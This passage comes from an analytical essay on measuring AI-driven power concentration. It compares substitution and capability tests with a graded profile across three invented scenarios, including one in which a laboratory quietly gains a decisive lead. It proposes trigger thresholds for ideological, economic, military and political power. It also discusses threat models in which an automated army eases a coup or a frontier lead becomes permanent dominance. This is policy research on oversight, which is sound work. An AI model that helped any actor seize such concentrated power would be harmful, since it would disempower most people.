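Three invented cases show where the approaches differ. The substitution test is met if σ is above 1 in the economy as a whole. The capability test is met if the best AI system, deployed or not, outperforms people at more than half of the paid work, weighted by value, on a list fixed in 2026. The graded profile has separate measures for the economy, the armed forces, the government and public opinion, and no overall threshold.

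| | Substitution test | Capability test | Graded profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do most tasks, but labour's share stays high | No | Yes | High automation, but production still depends fully on people |
| Labour's share falls, but the army and civil service stay human | Yes | No | Large change in the economy, little elsewhere |
| Firms use little AI, but one laboratory is far ahead | No | Yes, if outsiders can test its system | Almost no change |

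**Most tasks automated.** As in the task model discussed earlier, machines do 90 percent of tasks, but they are so productive that their work is cheap, and labour receives 92 percent of income. The elasticity is 0.5, so output would fall to zero if people stopped working. The substitution test correctly indicates that people still have great leverage in production, but it gives no warning that labour's share would drop to 9 percent if machines reached 99 percent of tasks. The capability test gives that warning, but it would be wrong to infer from it that people had already lost their leverage.

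The profile records both facts, but it can't show which tasks machines will learn next, and national figures may not show which workers have leverage. If only one worker in ten can do the remaining tasks, the other nine would gain little leverage by withholding their labor.

**A falling labour share and a human army.** In this economy σ is 2 and capital has grown tenfold, so labour's share has fallen from 60 to 32 percent. AI outperforms people at only 40 percent of the work on the list, but consumers readily switch to goods that machines can make. The substitution test detects that income is moving to the owners of capital, and the capability test does not. But the substitution test misses that soldiers and officials can still refuse orders, and that a strike by all workers would still cut output by 54 percent.

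The profile separates the economy from the army, as an analyst would want here. But it shows only the level of power in each area, and power in one area can turn into power in another. The owners could buy newspapers or finance a party, and factories that build warehouse robots might be able to equip an army within months.

**One laboratory ahead.** In this scenario, firms use AI for 3 percent of tasks, σ is 0.6 and labour's share is still 60 percent, but one company has automated its own research and has an unreleased system that could do 70 percent of the work on the list. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* includes a fictional story that starts this way, with a company called Apex AI whose system matches human scientists at AI research in 2029. The substitution test doesn't detect the unreleased system. The capability test detects it only if the company lets outsiders run the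 test, and a pass doesn't show how far behind the nearest rival is.

The profile does badly in this case because all its measures concern power that somebody already exercises over the economy, the state or public opinion, and the company hasn't used its advantage yet. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a company or country at the frontier could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance. *Causal Power* asks what happens to a decisive lead if adoption lags behind capability. Slow adoption could protect other people, because the company would still need their money, chips and electricity, or it could hide the danger until the company no longer needed those resources. A useful profile would therefore need to list the lead separately and record what the company still has to obtain from others.

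### A profile with triggers

One compromise is to measure power on several scales and use sharp thresholds to trigger particular decisions. The scales could follow the sociologist Michael Mann's four sources of social power. Ideological power is control over meaning and norms, economic power comes from organising production and exchange, military power is organised force, and political power is control of the state. According to Knowt's study notes, *The Sources of Social Power*, Mann measures power by organisational capacity, logistics and reach. These measures suit the compromise because an inspector can count how many units a commander controls or how many people a platform reaches.

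The 2026 essay uses the same four sources. It observes that people can convert one kind of power into another, for example when a businessman backs a politician, but that the four are surprisingly independent. A powerful official may be unable to become rich or famous. The essay also says that the other three kinds tend to end up as political power.

A profile might look like this, with the lead in AI research as a fifth entry. The thresholds are only illustrations:

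| Source | Graded measure | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological | Share of people who get most of their news through AI systems under one controller | 30% | Independent audit of those systems |
| Economic | People's share of tax revenue; output lost if they stop working | Revenue share below half | Vote on a public investment fund |
| Military | Share of units that can act without soldiers; number of independent people who can stop an order | Any new unit that one person could command alone | No deployment until a second authority can block orders |
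| Political | Share of official decisions that AI makes; number of officials who can refuse | AI is about to take over police or tax enforcement | Approval by the legislature and a right of appeal to a person |
| Lead in AI research | Speed-up from automation; months to the nearest rival | Research continues at three-quarters of its normal speed without staff | Permanent access for outside evaluators |

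Nobody should average these scores, because low scores elsewhere could hide a high one for the army.

Separate triggers avoid that problem but produce more false alarms. If each of the five has a 5 percent chance of going off needlessly in a given year, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm a year is 23 percent. That rate is tolerable if a trigger leads to an audit, but would be very expensive if it led to a halt to all AI development. More expensive responses should therefore require stronger evidence.

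*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* also combines degrees with a threshold. It allows for different levels of concentration but reserves "extreme" for enduring and severe disempowerment of most people in the world. This is a sensible way to decide which scenarios deserve the most attention, but it can't serve as a trigger for action, because nobody could confirm that the disempowerment was enduring until long after it could have been prevented.

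### The data a profile would need

Some of the economic data already exist. Governments publish their revenue by type of tax, and the Stanford tracker covers capital's share of income. Estimating the output at risk from a general strike would require more data, such as which tasks have no machine alternative and how long it would take to train replacements. Simple measures of size could provide a baseline. According to 80,000 Hours, no country now earns more than a quarter of world output, no company earns as much as 1 percent, and more than two billion people live in electoral democracies.

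For the military and political entries, researchers could start from existing forecasts of coups. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* reports that the military's influence in government is the strongest predictor, more than six times as important as the next variable. Predicted risk is also about ten percentage points higher in countries that had a coup in the past five years. But these findings come from human armies. An automated army might have no political influence of its own and still make a coup easier for whoever commands it, so the strongest predictor could indicate a lower risk when the risk had actually risen.

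Tests of AI models can't fill this gap by themselves. EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Research* describes a paper in which Zhijing Jin and colleagues argue that AI safety needs evaluations of whole systems, including AI's combined effects on institutions, as well as benchmarks for individual models. For an army, this would mean a register of automated units that lists who can command each one and who can change its software. Governments will want to keep much of that secret, so a court or a parliamentary committee could hold the full register and publish only the number of independent people whose agreement an order requires.

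Even that number could mislead if the people on the list approve whatever the machine recommends. An officer who has two seconds to review each order is unlikely to stop a coup. Inspectors could test this during exercises with disarmed weapons by sending orders that the officers ought to refuse and counting how many they stop. For AI companies, the equivalent evidence would include experiment logs, computing use and the results of tests on unreleased systems. Estimating the gap between the leader and its nearest rival would require access to this evidence from at least two competing companies.
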